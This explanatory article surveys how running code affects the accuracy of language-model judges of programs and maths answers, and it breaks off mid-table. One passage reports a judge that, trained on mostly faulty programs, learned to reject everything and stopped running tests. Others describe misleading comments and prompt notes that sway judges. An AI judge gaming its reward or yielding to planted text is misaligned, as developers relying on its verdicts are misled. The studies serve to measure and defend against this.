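# How much running code improves the accuracy of language-model judges of code and mathematics

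## What is being compared, and how is a judge's accuracy measured?

LLM-as-a-judge means using a large language model to evaluate answers, often ones that another language model wrote. Developers use such judges to pick the best of several attempts at a problem and to supply the reward signal when they train new models. In programming and mathematics, the judge mostly checks whether a program or an answer is correct. A reading-only judge does this using only the text of the problem and the answer. An execution-augmented judge also runs code, calls a solver or sees execution output before it decides.

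*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 42 studies of language-model judges in software engineering, lists judging without running the code as a characteristic of the method. This is convenient because good test suites take human effort to write, and some programs, such as web scrapers, are hard to test at all. Judges that run code lose some of this convenience but gain evidence from the run.

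### A program with an off-by-one error

Take the task of returning the largest number in a list, and suppose a model has written this program:

```python
def largest(a):
    best = a[0]
    for i in range(1, len(a) - 1):
        if a[i] > best:
            best = a[i]
    return best
```

In Python, `range(1, k)` runs only up to k − 1, so the program never checks the last element. The routine looks familiar, and its starting value and comparison are sensible. To reject it, a reading-only judge has to detect the `- 1` and work out its effect. Working through the list [4, 9, 2] by hand gives the correct answer, 9, which could reinforce the wrong verdict. An execution-augmented judge can run the program on a boundary case, the two-element list [3, 7], and get 3 instead of 7. That list is a counterexample, meaning a legal input on which a program gives a wrong result, crashes or exceeds its limits.

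Running the code shows only what the program does. The judge still had to think of trying a two-element list and know that the answer should be 7. Both steps are more difficult when the problem is harder.

Real contest programs fail in equally small ways. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Arbiter, a trained judge that writes and runs its own tests. Arbiter found an error in a program that had full marks on the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). The problem asks for an array that meets constraints on the minimum and maximum of its intervals. The program used zero to mean "no minimum recorded", although zero is also a legal minimum. Arbiter found this error in the source code and ran the program on a 14-byte input that asks for a one-element array whose minimum must be 0. The program returned −1, although [0] is a valid answer.

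### Four ways in which execution enters a judgment

Arbiter writes its own code, and Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, describe this way of judging as a loop. At step k the judge writes some reasoning r_k and a piece of code c_k. An interpreter I runs the code and returns the output o_k = I(c_k). All three join the record s from which the judge continues (⊕ stands for appending):

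s_k = s_(k−1) ⊕ r_k ⊕ c_k ⊕ o_k

The loop ends when the judge gives its verdict. In one example, the judge must decide which of two letters to a friend follows an instruction to write in capitals and use the letter O at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, counted 23 and 20 Os by reading. A judge trained from the same model ran a few lines of Python, counted 58 and 60, and found that only one of the texts was entirely in capitals.

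When a judge checks a program, the code it runs is often a generated test, which is an input, usually with an expected output, that a model writes to check the program. The expected output is meant to be what a correct program would return, but it can be wrong. The judge may also write a slow but simple solution and compare the two programs on random inputs. Arbiter did this 100,000 times for one candidate before accepting it. A program that passes generated tests may still be wrong. Some researchers give an existing model a code interpreter through its prompt without training it further, which is untrained tool use. Xu et al. and Deng et al. trained models to judge with the interpreter.

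Other judges run nothing themselves and receive supplied output, meaning execution results that others have produced and put in the prompt. A judge of compiler tests described by He and colleagues reads the compiler's messages and the results of the run. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three judges received recordings of a coding agent's tool calls and execution feedback, along with the benchmark's own test results. They were instructed to classify how the agent had checked its work and to separate checks it had executed from those it had only planned. A judge that receives supplied output doesn't have to choose what to run, but it still has to interpret the results.

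Checking mathematics often requires a solver or a proof checker. A solver searches for values that satisfy a set of formal constraints, or establishes that none exist. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid under the checker's rules. Both need formalization, which means translating a problem or a proof step into a language the tool can process. If the translation contains a mistake, the tool correctly judges a different statement from the intended one.

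An execution trace records the steps a program took and the values its variables held. For `largest` on [3, 7], the trace would show that `best` was set to 3, the loop body never ran, and the function returned 3. The final output is enough to show that the function failed, but the trace also points to the loop as the likely cause.

### One answer, two answers or several

In pointwise judging, the judge is given a problem x and a single answer y and returns a score s(x, y), which may be just accept or reject. In pairwise judging, it chooses between two answers, and in listwise judging, it chooses the best of several. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses pointwise judging to avoid position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt.

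Accuracy percentages from these formats are not directly comparable. Random choice scores 50% on pairs and 25% on lists of four, while in pointwise judging the score from guessing depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. If every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, the format also gives the judge a hint, because ruling out one answer identifies the other as correct. The format names can also mislead. In training, Xu and colleagues count a pointwise judgment as right when the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one, which is a comparison even though the judge scores each answer separately.

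In best-of-n selection, a system generates n candidate answers and keeps the one the judge ranks highest. This can be done with any of the formats. Deng and colleagues ask Arbiter about each candidate separately, up to eight times, and keep the one it accepts the most times.

### Where the correct labels come from

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need to know which answers are correct. For contest programs they usually rely on the official test suite. Deng and colleagues built their benchmark, USACO-Judge, from 900 programs for 39 problems of the 2026 contests, and labeled each program by running it on the official tests. Such tests miss some faults. Besides the 14-byte case, Arbiter broke a fully accepted program whose final loop runs 40 billion times when all 200,000 cows in the input share one strategy. UOJ-Bench, an older benchmark that they also use, has a section of 1,046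 programs that passed the standard tests but failed on an input that another user found later. When scoring judges on USACO-Judge, Deng and colleagues therefore count an officially accepted program as faulty if a validated counterexample breaks it. Tests can also reject a correct program because the expected output is wrong or a slow run exceeds the time limit. Deng and colleagues ran accepted programs several times to catch unstable timings.

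Reference answers serve the same purpose in mathematics. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, took 116 grade-school problems that the model GPT-4o had failed and paired each reference answer with GPT-4o's wrong one. Selecting failed problems overrepresents those with wrong reference answers, because a model that solves such a problem correctly appears to fail. Findeis and colleagues reviewed the validity of their problems for this dataset. Matching final answers can also reward a lucky guess. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were correct, partly because a model can guess the right option in a multiple-choice question after nonsensical reasoning.

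Human votes are the weakest source for questions of correctness because people may prefer a false answer. Frick and colleagues also collected 16,038 votes from 6,120 people who compared two anonymous answers on a public website, and excluded ties when computing accuracy. Findeis and colleagues tested how well annotators judge correctness, using long factual texts with planted errors. Excluding ties, the annotators agreed with the known labels 76.83% of the time. Code differs from factual prose, but there is little reason to expect untrained voters to judge contest programs more accurately.

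### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels. It mixes two errors. False acceptance means judging a wrong answer to be correct, and false rejection means judging a correct answer to be wrong. If q is the share of correct answers in the set, FA the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FR the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

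accuracy = q(1 − FR) + (1 − q)(1 − FA)

The constant-verdict baseline is the accuracy a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict. USACO-Judge contains 300 accepted programs and 600 faulty ones, so a judge that rejects every program is 66.7% accurate. The table compares this judge with two hypothetical ones.

| Judge on 300 correct and 600 faulty programs | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
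|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 600 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Rejects almost everything | 60 | 570 | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| Equally good on both groups | 210 | 420 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the mean of the two success rates, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing judges and gives an example in which plain accuracy favours the judge that misses more rule violations. The two judges check 1,000 answers, 83 of which contain a violation. One judge finds 76% of the violations and has 85% accuracy, while the other finds 57% and has 90%. A judge that always answered "no violation" would have a higher accuracy than either, at 91.7%.

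Models can learn this shortcut. Deng and colleagues trained one experimental judge on programs of which 85% were faulty, and rewarded it only for matching the correct verdict. The reward rose, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and the judge's average number of calls to its code interpreter fell from 4.9 to below one.

Which error does more harm depends on how the judge is used. Accepting a faulty program can end its repair too early, while rejecting a correct one discards a good candidate. Deng and colleagues compared two training runs, one of which had an extra penalty for false acceptance, on the 630 harder programs of USACO-Judge. Their precision and recall figures imply that the penalty cut false acceptance from about 11% to 7% of faulty programs and raised false rejection from 23% to 37% of correct ones.

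Even a low rate of false acceptance inflates the score when a system makes many attempts at each problem. If a judge accepts 2% of wrong programs, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 128 wrong programs is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reports this kind of inflation for a damaged code model, some of whose programs do not parse. When a problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts passed, the model scored 95.2% with a strong reading judge and 30.2% with execution.

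Counterexample success is the share of faulty programs for which the judge supplies a counterexample that running the program confirms. In USACO-Judge, the judge submits a short generator that prints one input. A validator checks that the input is legal, and the evaluators run the candidate and a reference solution on it. The judge sees neither the official tests nor the reference solution, and it does not learn the result. A reading-only judge can also be scored this way, since it can write an input without running anything. A major advantage of this measure is that guessing "faulty" doesn't raise the score. For example, every program that Deng and colleagues use from UOJ-Bench is faulty, so a judge that rejects everything would have perfect verdict accuracy but zero counterexample success.

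Counterexample success does not cover correct programs, so it cannot replace verdict accuracy. During one of Deng and colleagues' training runs, counterexample success rose from 59.8% to 60.9% while verdict accuracy fell from 74.8% to 57.8%.

### The share of errors that execution recovers

A gain of five points means little when the reading-only judge starts at 50% and a great deal when it starts at 93%. A simple correction is to divide the gain by the errors that were there to remove. With both accuracies in percent,

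recovered share = (A_exec − A_read) / (100 − A_read)

A rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% recovers half the errors, and so does a rise from 90% to 95%. A fall from 60% to 56% gives −10%, because the tool added a tenth as many errors as the reader already made. The ratio becomes unstable when the reader's accuracy is near 100%, where a few wrong labels can outnumber the judge's real mistakes. It also doesn't account for the constant-verdict baseline. On USACO-Judge, a reader at 60% is less accurate than a judge that rejects everything, so part of any "recovery" from there requires no understanding of the programs.

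### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The recovered share measures the effect of execution only if nothing else changes, including the model and its training. Xu and colleagues ran one such test by disabling code execution during training while keeping the training data identical. Deng and colleagues report results for one base model without tools, with tools, and after training, which separates the effect of the tools from the effect of training.

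Both judges should also see the same items. When Deng and colleagues tested how well Arbiter picks the best program from a pool, they generated new pools and compared the results with published figures for older pools. They checked that the pools had similar average success rates, but pools with similar averages can still differ in how hard they are to judge.

The prompt can substantially change a judge's accuracy, and therefore how much a tool appears to help. On their factual texts, Findeis and colleagues raised GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels from 63% to 78% by changing only the prompt and the way they extracted its answer. By the formula above, that recovers 41% of the errors without any tool. Web search appeared to add 18 points over the simple prompt (63% to 81%) but two points over the elaborate one (78% to 80%).

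Experiments with tools can most easily fail to keep the computing budget equal, because tool use takes many turns. On the harder USACO-Judge programs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote on average 10,900 tokens (word fragments) per program without tools and 70,000 with them. A judge without tools could use the larger budget to reason for longer, or to judge each program six times and take a vote. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) has the same imbalance, because it compares judges that cannot run code with one that may run Python for up to eight turns. Its treatment of failures is worth copying, though. A reply that breaks off, cannot be parsed or runs out of turns counts as a decline for every judge, so the judge that can run code is not excused for failed runs.

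### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark is a sample of possible items, and its accuracies carry sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p, written as a fraction, on n independent items:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. At 80% accuracy on 900 programs, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points and the interval is about ±2.6 points. At 70% accuracy on 116 problems, the standard error is 4.3 points and the interval is ±8.3 points, so a small benchmark cannot reliably detect a gain of a few points.

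Related items increase the uncertainty further. The harder part of USACO-Judge has 30 programs for each of 21 problems, and a judge that misunderstands a problem may fail on many of its programs. Miller's correction for such clusters made the standard error about three times larger on one reading-comprehension benchmark. The same increase here would raise 1.3 points to about 4.

Testing both judges on the same items narrows the interval around the difference in their accuracy, because items that both get right or both get wrong drop out of the difference. Suppose both judges assess 900 programs, and the execution-augmented judge alone is right on 60 while the reading-only judge alone is right on 30. The execution-augmented judge is then 3.3 points more accurate. Miller's formula for paired scores, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026)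 extends to more than two models, gives an interval of about ±2.1 points, which excludes zero. If the reading-only judge scored 75% and a paper printed only the two totals, a reader would have to treat them as independent, and the interval would widen to ±3.9 points.

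## How accurate are judges that only read the answer?

The best reading-only judge in *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) picked the correct program 82% of the time when given one correct and one wrong program for the same contest problem. Guessing would give 50%. The paper tested 26 models on 5,352 pairs.

### How Jiang and colleagues built the pairs

Jiang and colleagues started from 1,055 contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Strong models of the time, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, wrote several programs for each problem, and the problem's test suite determined which programs were correct. Each pair contained a program that passed every test and a program that failed at least one. Problems on which a model's attempts all passed or all failed gave no pair.

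The benchmark has three tasks. In code generation (2,103 pairs), the judge picks the correct program. In code repair (2,409 pairs), it gets a faulty program with the error message from a failed test, and picks the better of two attempted repairs. The error message gives the judge a little output, but from the faulty program and not the repairs. In test generation (840 pairs), the judge gets only the problem and two tests, and picks the test whose expected output is right.

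General-purpose models were prompted to solve the problem themselves, then compare the two answers and choose one, with no ties allowed. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and its score is the average over the two orders. A judge that always chose the first answer would therefore score 50%.

The table shows six of the judges. The columns for easy, medium and hard pairs refer to code generation.

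| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard | All code generation | Average of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 98.9% | 90.0% | 62.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 98.6% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 79.2% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.1% | 89.7% | 49.3% | 76.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.5% | 78.1% | 47.8% | 71.2% | 65.6% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 72.6% | 61.8% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 59.1% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 50.7% | 54.0% | 52.9% |

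The median judge averaged about 66%. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, did much better than the rest. All nine non-reasoning judges averaged below 60%, including 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically as judges. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model about a ninth of that size, beat them. An experiment that adds a code interpreter to a non-reasoning model therefore starts from a low baseline, and letting the model reason for longer without the interpreter might have produced part of the same gain.

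These judges date from 2025 or earlier. The conference version of the benchmark (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) again covers 26 models. Newer models can still do badly on other judging tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked recent coding models whether finished changes to software projects were correct, and the models were right 53% of the time. This figure doesn't update the 82%, because reviewing a change to a whole project is a different task from choosing between two short programs.

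### How much of the fall with difficulty is real

Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy drops from 99% on easy pairs to 62% on hard ones, but Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by the judges' own results, counting a pair as hard if few of the strongest models judged it correctly. Pairs chosen this way would have low scores even if all pairs were equally difficult. For example, if four judges decided by flipping coins and "hard" meant that at most one of them was right, they would average 20% on the hard pairs.

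The same selection would also pick out any mislabeled pairs, just as selecting failed mathematics problems picks out wrong reference answers. This may contribute to scores such as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's 36.6% on hard code generation, which is far worse than guessing. Another explanation is that many models mistake the same wrong programs for correct ones.

Comparing results by which model wrote the programs avoids this circularity. Twelve judges that read only the code averaged 79.5% when Claude-3.7-Sonnet had written the two programs and 62.1% when Gemini-2.5-Pro had. Gemini-2.5-Pro as a judge fell from 90.5% to 72.9%, and Claude-4-Sonnet from 87.4% to 69.0%. With 325 and 256 pairs, differences this large are well outside the sampling error. The problems also differed between the two sets, because a model contributes a pair only for a problem it sometimes fails, and a stronger model tends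 to fail on harder problems. The fall therefore reflects both harder problems and subtler mistakes, which developers also face when they use a judge to check a strong model.

The decline is steeper when the judge has to choose among several candidates. Jiang and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred the correct program to every wrong one. Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeded in 81.9% of cases when Claude-3.7-Sonnet had written the programs and in 42.5% when it had written them itself.

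There is evidence that judges of mathematics become less consistent on harder comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) covers five areas, including mathematics, and compares easy sets, where the answers differ clearly in quality, with hard sets, where they differ subtly. Across all five areas together, two measures of inconsistency roughly tripled from the easy sets to the hard ones. The first measures whether a judge keeps to its verdict on a pair of answers, and the second whether its verdicts on several answers are logically compatible. Neither measures accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. The baseline accuracy for judging mathematics therefore has to come from the reading-only judge in each experiment on tools.

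### Answer order and scoring format

Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude-3.7-Sonnet tended to prefer whichever answer came second, while Qwen3-32B preferred the first in code generation and the second in code repair. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the least affected. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also reports that stronger judges have less position bias but still have some.

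Averaging accuracy over both answer orders hides a judge's sensitivity to position. A judge that scores 80% when the correct answer comes first and 66% when it comes second averages 73%, but a developer who shows it each pair only once will get either 80% or 66%. When a judge with tools is compared to one without, both should see each pair in both orders. Otherwise a tool could appear to help only because it made the judge less sensitive to position.

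Pointwise judging was less accurate than pairwise judging. Jiang and colleagues asked ten models to score each program from 1 to 5 and counted the higher-scoring program in each pair as the model's choice. About half of the pairs ended in a tie. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher on 46.1% of pairs, the wrong one higher on 7.3%, and both the same on 46.6%. Much of the gap between the two formats comes from counting ties as failures. If ties were settled by a coin flip, QwQ-32B would be right on about 69% of pairs, compared with 77% in the pairwise format. The remaining eight points come from seeing both programs together. But developers often can't use pairwise judging, because they have a single program to accept or reject rather than a pair known to contain exactly one correct program.

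### Which mistakes readers make

Older experiments on single programs show how often judges accept wrong code and how often they reject correct code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, eight models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. The best, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. On Python it was too strict, accepting 35% of the wrong functions but rejecting 54% of the correct ones. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. The judge rejected some correct functions for being inefficient, although the question did not ask about efficiency.

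In *CodeJudge-Eval*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked judges whether a program was correct and, if not, how it failed. Some of the 1,860 programs return a wrong answer, some crash and some exceed a two-second time limit. When the judge only had to say whether a program was correct, failed to compile or had some other error, GPT-4o was 84.3% accurate. The constant-verdict baseline was 81.2%, because most of the programs had errors. When the judge had to distinguish nine outcomes, including combinations of wrong answers, crashes and timeouts, GPT-4o was 30.8% accurate, against a baseline of 25.5%.

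Claude-3.5-Sonnet's accuracy on the simpler version was 80.1%, slightly below the constant-verdict baseline, but it was much better at recognizing the less common outcomes. Its macro F1 score, which gives each outcome equal weight, was 50.8, compared with 29.9 for the baseline and 38.2 for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had higher accuracy.

### Comments and variable names that change the verdict

Comments don't affect what a program does, but they can change the decision of a judge that only reads the code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong human solution per problem. They removed the existing comments and then made one of six changes that didn't affect the program's behaviour. Four added comments, such as "correct code", a claim that an expert or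 a beginner wrote the program, or a false description of the task. Another replaced variable names with random letters, and the last inserted a function that the program never calls.

The false task descriptions hurt GPT-4o the most, raising its rate of false rejection on Java programs from 13.5% to 40.2%. The comment "correct code" instead made judges accept more programs, and the open model LLaMA-3.1-70B was especially susceptible. On Python programs, its false acceptance rose from 16.5% to 41.9% and its false rejection fell from 51.0% to 16.7%. Because this judge had been too strict, the misleading comment raised its overall accuracy from about 66% to 71%, even though it now accepted more than twice as many wrong programs.

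Random variable names and large amounts of unused code usually made judges more lenient. When eight unused functions were added to the programs, Gemini-2.0-Flash accepted 53% of wrong Python programs, up from 37%, while its false rejections fell from 20% to 11%. Moon and colleagues tested models released between 2023 and early 2025, none of which was a dedicated reasoning model. Jiang and colleagues include reasoning models in the published version of their paper, and report that all of their judges are sensitive to variable names and misleading comments.

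Text outside the program can have similar effects. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept each pair of answers fixed and added notes about them to the prompt. One note credited the first answer with "rich formatting and engaging trivia", which has no bearing on correctness. This note reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy in choosing between tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. Such notes raised accuracy when they favoured the correct answer and lowered it when they favoured the wrong one. Neither these notes nor comments in the code change the result of running it, although a judge could still ignore that result in favour of a comment.

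### Writing tests without running them

Moon and colleagues examined whether a judge could get some of the benefit of running tests just by thinking of test cases. They used the same model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and the same Python programs as before, but the new prompt told the judge to write test cases before scoring and to evaluate the program against them. The judge ran no code, so it had to work out what the program would return on each test by reading it. This extra step required more output.

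The biases shrank but did not disappear. On wrong programs, the average change in accuracy across the six manipulations fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points, and on correct programs it fell from 5.2 to 4.2. The comment "correct code" still raised false acceptance by 6.7 points, down from 11.7 under the original prompt.

The judge's accuracy on the unmodified programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. It accepted fewer of the wrong programs (30.3%, down from 36.5%) but rejected more of the correct ones (36.2%, up from 20.3%). A likely reason is that the judge worked through the tests without running them and made mistakes about either the expected output or what the program would return. Running the tests would prevent mistakes about what the program returns, but not about the expected output.

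### Checking claims without new evidence

Another way to strengthen a judge is to divide the work among several copies of a model. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, tested MARCH, a published pipeline of this kind that runs no code, on CodeJudgeBench. For each program, a "solver" reads the problem and the program and judges whether the program is correct. A "proposer" turns that judgment into a list of claims that can be checked one by one. A "checker" then assesses each claim from the problem and the program, without seeing the solver's reasoning, so that it cannot repeat it. The pipeline picks the program for which the checker accepts more of the claims.

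Aly and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, both directly as judges and inside the pipeline. The models and the pairs were therefore the same, while the pipeline used more computation. It did far worse:

| Difficulty | Asked directly | Pipeline | Share of pairs kept by the filter | Pipeline on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.3% | 28.7% | 62.5% | 43.5% |
| Medium | 75.0% | 21.2% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
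| Hard | 45.1% | 13.5% | 37.9% | 28.9% |
| All | 73.4% | 20.7% | 50.6% | 36.9% |

The direct scores fall as difficulty rises, much as they did for Jiang and colleagues, but both sets of results use the same difficulty labels, so the 45.1% on hard pairs is partly due to how the pairs were selected. The pipeline scored below 50% because it often declared the two programs equally good, which counted as a failure.

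Aly and colleagues attribute the ties to the proposer, which generated the same questions about both programs in 76.6% of comparisons. Questions such as whether a program reads its input correctly or handles the main case will often have the same answer for a correct program and one with a subtle bug. The checker also accepted 80.7% of the claims, leaving few disagreements that could distinguish the programs.

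The filter in the table tests this explanation by withholding any pair for which the proposer's questions were identical, before the checker runs. Accuracy on the remaining pairs was 14 to 15 points higher than accuracy without the filter at every level of difficulty. The figures in the table imply that the pipeline had been right on only about 4% of the withheld pairs, which fits the idea that identical questions led to ties. Even with the filter, the pipeline was right on 36.9% of the pairs it answered, while the direct judge was right on 73.4% of all pairs.

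Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. A filter that removed every comparison with identical questions would have removed 76.6% of comparisons, but this one removed 49.4%. Aly and colleagues also report a tie rate of 78 to 95%, which is impossible across all the easy pairs if the pipeline was right on 28.7% of them. These tie rates probably describe only part of the experiment. The gap between the pipeline and the direct judge is too large for these inconsistencies to change the main result.

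Aly and colleagues conclude from this failure that evidence must meet two conditions to help a judge choose between two candidate answers. It must be independent of the answer under review, because otherwise the checker rereads the answer and agrees with it. It must also differ between the two candidates, because identical evidence gives no reason to prefer either. The second condition is easy to overlook when a judge checks factual claims against retrieved documents, because different claims usually lead to different evidence.

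Asking the same model repeatedly can fail to meet the first condition. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that panels of repeated samples add little when their errors are correlated. If a model misreads a loop the same way each time, a majority vote will confirm the misreading.

Whether running a program meets both conditions depends on the input. For the faulty `largest` function from the previous section, the list [4, 9, 2] meets only the first condition, because a correct version would return the same output. The list [3, 7] meets both, because a correct version would return a different output.

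## Does giving a judge a code interpreter make it more accurate?

Giving a judge an interpreter does not reliably make it more accurate. Findeis and colleagues greatly improved a model's judgments of contest programs by making it test each program in a fixed procedure, although their choice of programs exaggerates the gain. Xu and colleagues gave three existing models a Python interpreter through the prompt. The models became worse at judging code, or at best no better, but mostly improved on mathematics. Two of them improved at both after being trained to judge with the interpreter.

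### Two earlier judges with tools

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023) presents Themis, a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train another model on the scores. Themis can call a tool, then writes a rationale based on any result and outputs a single number. It needs its own training and a modified architecture, so it cannot be added to a closed commercial model. Findeis and colleagues later tested Themis on their own pairs of answers. It agreed with the correct labels 48.0% to 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, though they acknowledge that their set-up may have been at fault. Themis's code tool also needs ready-made unit tests, which most collections of paired answers don't include.

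*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) combines a conventional reward model with separate checks. A router selects the checks an answer needs, "verification agents" carry them out, and a final component merges the results into a score. The agents check factual claims and compliance with instructions, but not whether code is correct. Xu and colleagues rebuilt this system around the open model Qwen3-8B. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, the system scored 73.0%, compared with 58.4% for Qwen3-8B alone. On CodeJudgeBench, the set of program pairs described in the previous section, the system had no suitable check and scored 59.2%, compared with 60.8% for Qwen3-8B alone.

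### A fixed procedure for running tools

Findeis and colleagues' judge leaves the underlying model unchanged and decides for it when to use a tool. It compares two answers in four steps:

1. The model reads each answer separately and fills in a short form, which includes the question of whether the text "might benefit from running code".
2. Every tool selected by the form runs on each answer separately. The code tool is OpenAI's code interpreter, with a prompt that describes the program as a student's work and asks the model to write and run unit tests. It may run code several times, but passes on only its final conclusion.
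3. The model receives the question, both answers and the tools' conclusions, and chooses the better answer.
4. If no tool seems useful, the system skips steps 2 and 3 and returns the verdict of an ordinary reading-only judge. If a tool seems useful for only one of the two answers, the system falls back on the reading-only judge half the time.

There is also a web search tool for factual claims and a separate tool for mathematics. The mathematics tool uses the same interpreter as the general code tool but a different prompt, because the general tool did not work well on mathematics in early tests.

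Although Findeis and colleagues describe this as adding tools to existing judges, the system fell back on the existing judge for only 0.2% of the contest programs and 0.3% of the grade-school problems. The other verdicts came from the short prompt in step 3, not the existing judge's own prompt. The comparison therefore uses the same items but changes the prompt along with the tools. It also doesn't equalize the amount of computation, since the tool procedure used most of the computation in the experiments.

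This matters most for the strongest reading-only judge, which uses GPT-4o and the ArenaHard prompt. This long prompt asks the model to write its own answer before comparing the two it is given, but the tool procedure drops that first step.

### The gain on contest programs

The largest improvement was on 310 pairs of programs based on APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests and reference solutions. Findeis and colleagues used the competition problems, which are the hardest in APPS, and paired each reference solution with a program written by GPT-4 that failed the tests.

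| Judge | Without tools | With tools | Share of errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% | 55% |

A score of 72% on 310 pairs has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so its 95% interval is about ±5 points. The 34-point difference between the two GPT-4o judges has a 95% interval of about ±7 points if their scores are treated as independent, so chance cannot explain the gain.

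However, both reading-only judges scored well below 50%. Across all the reading-only judges that Findeis and colleagues tested, accuracy ranged from 26% to 42%. A judge that merely failed to understand the programs would be guessing and would score about 50%, so these judges must have been responding to something that was more common in the wrong answers.

The likely cause is that, in every pair, people had written the correct program and GPT-4 the wrong one. The two kinds of program look different. In the pair printed in the paper, for example, the human program replaces Python's `input` function with its own reader, as contest programmers often do to make their programs run faster, while GPT-4's program reads its input in the standard way. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may favour text that resembles their own. A preference for tidier or more conventional code would have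 the same effect.

A judge that ignored the programs and guessed would therefore have gained 12 of the 34 points. Measured from 50%, the gain is 22 points and the recovered share is 44%. Even that may overstate the tool's effect, because a judge that only read two programs by the same author might do better than chance. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, where one model wrote both programs in a pair, even the non-reasoning judges mostly scored between 50% and 60%.

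The bias may also have lowered the score with tools. In step 3 the model still sees both programs, and a preference for GPT-4's style could outweigh an inconclusive test result. So the 34 points overstate how much the tool compensates for a failure to understand code, but 72% isn't necessarily the highest score the model could reach with the tool on these problems.

The wrong programs may also have been easy to expose. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a weak model's programs for competition problems often fail on the examples in the problem statement. Each example gives an input and its expected output, so a judge can catch such a program without inventing a test. Programs by stronger models are more likely to pass the examples and fail on a rarer case. The results don't show how often the judge's tests went beyond the examples.

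### Two different results in mathematics

On the 116 grade-school problems that GPT-4o had failed, the judges with tools agreed with the correct labels only about 56% of the time. The standard error is 4.6 points, so the 95% interval is 47% to 65%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt and no tools did better than every version with tools, but this ranking is also uncertain. With so few problems, the interval around a difference between two judges is about ±13 points if their scores are treated as independent.

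One of the problems shows why an interpreter may not help. Carlos plants a lemon tree for $90 and makes $7.50 a year from it after costs. How many years will it take before he starts earning money? GPT-4o answered 12, because 90 / 7.5 = 12. The reference answer is 13, because after 12 years Carlos has only recovered the $90. Both answers rely on the same division, so checking it in Python can't settle whether "starts earning money" means breaking even or making a profit.

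The choice of problems made this more likely, because GPT-4o had failed all of them and the main judges also used GPT-4o. A model that misreads a problem when answering it may repeat the misreading in the code that checks the answer. The code's result is then exact but not independent, and independence is the first of Aly and colleagues' conditions for useful evidence.

Wrong labels had little effect on the judges' measured accuracy. Findeis and colleagues solved the problems by hand or compared them with published corrections, and found two wrong reference answers. On those two problems, the judges with tools consistently chose GPT-4o's answer, which was correct, and were marked wrong. Correcting both labels would raise their accuracy by about 1.7 points.

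Tools did much better on RewardMATH, which has 483 mathematics problems, each with one correct and nine incorrect solutions. For each problem, Findeis and colleagues paired the correct solution with a randomly chosen incorrect one.

| GPT-4o's prompt | Without tools | With tools | Share of errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
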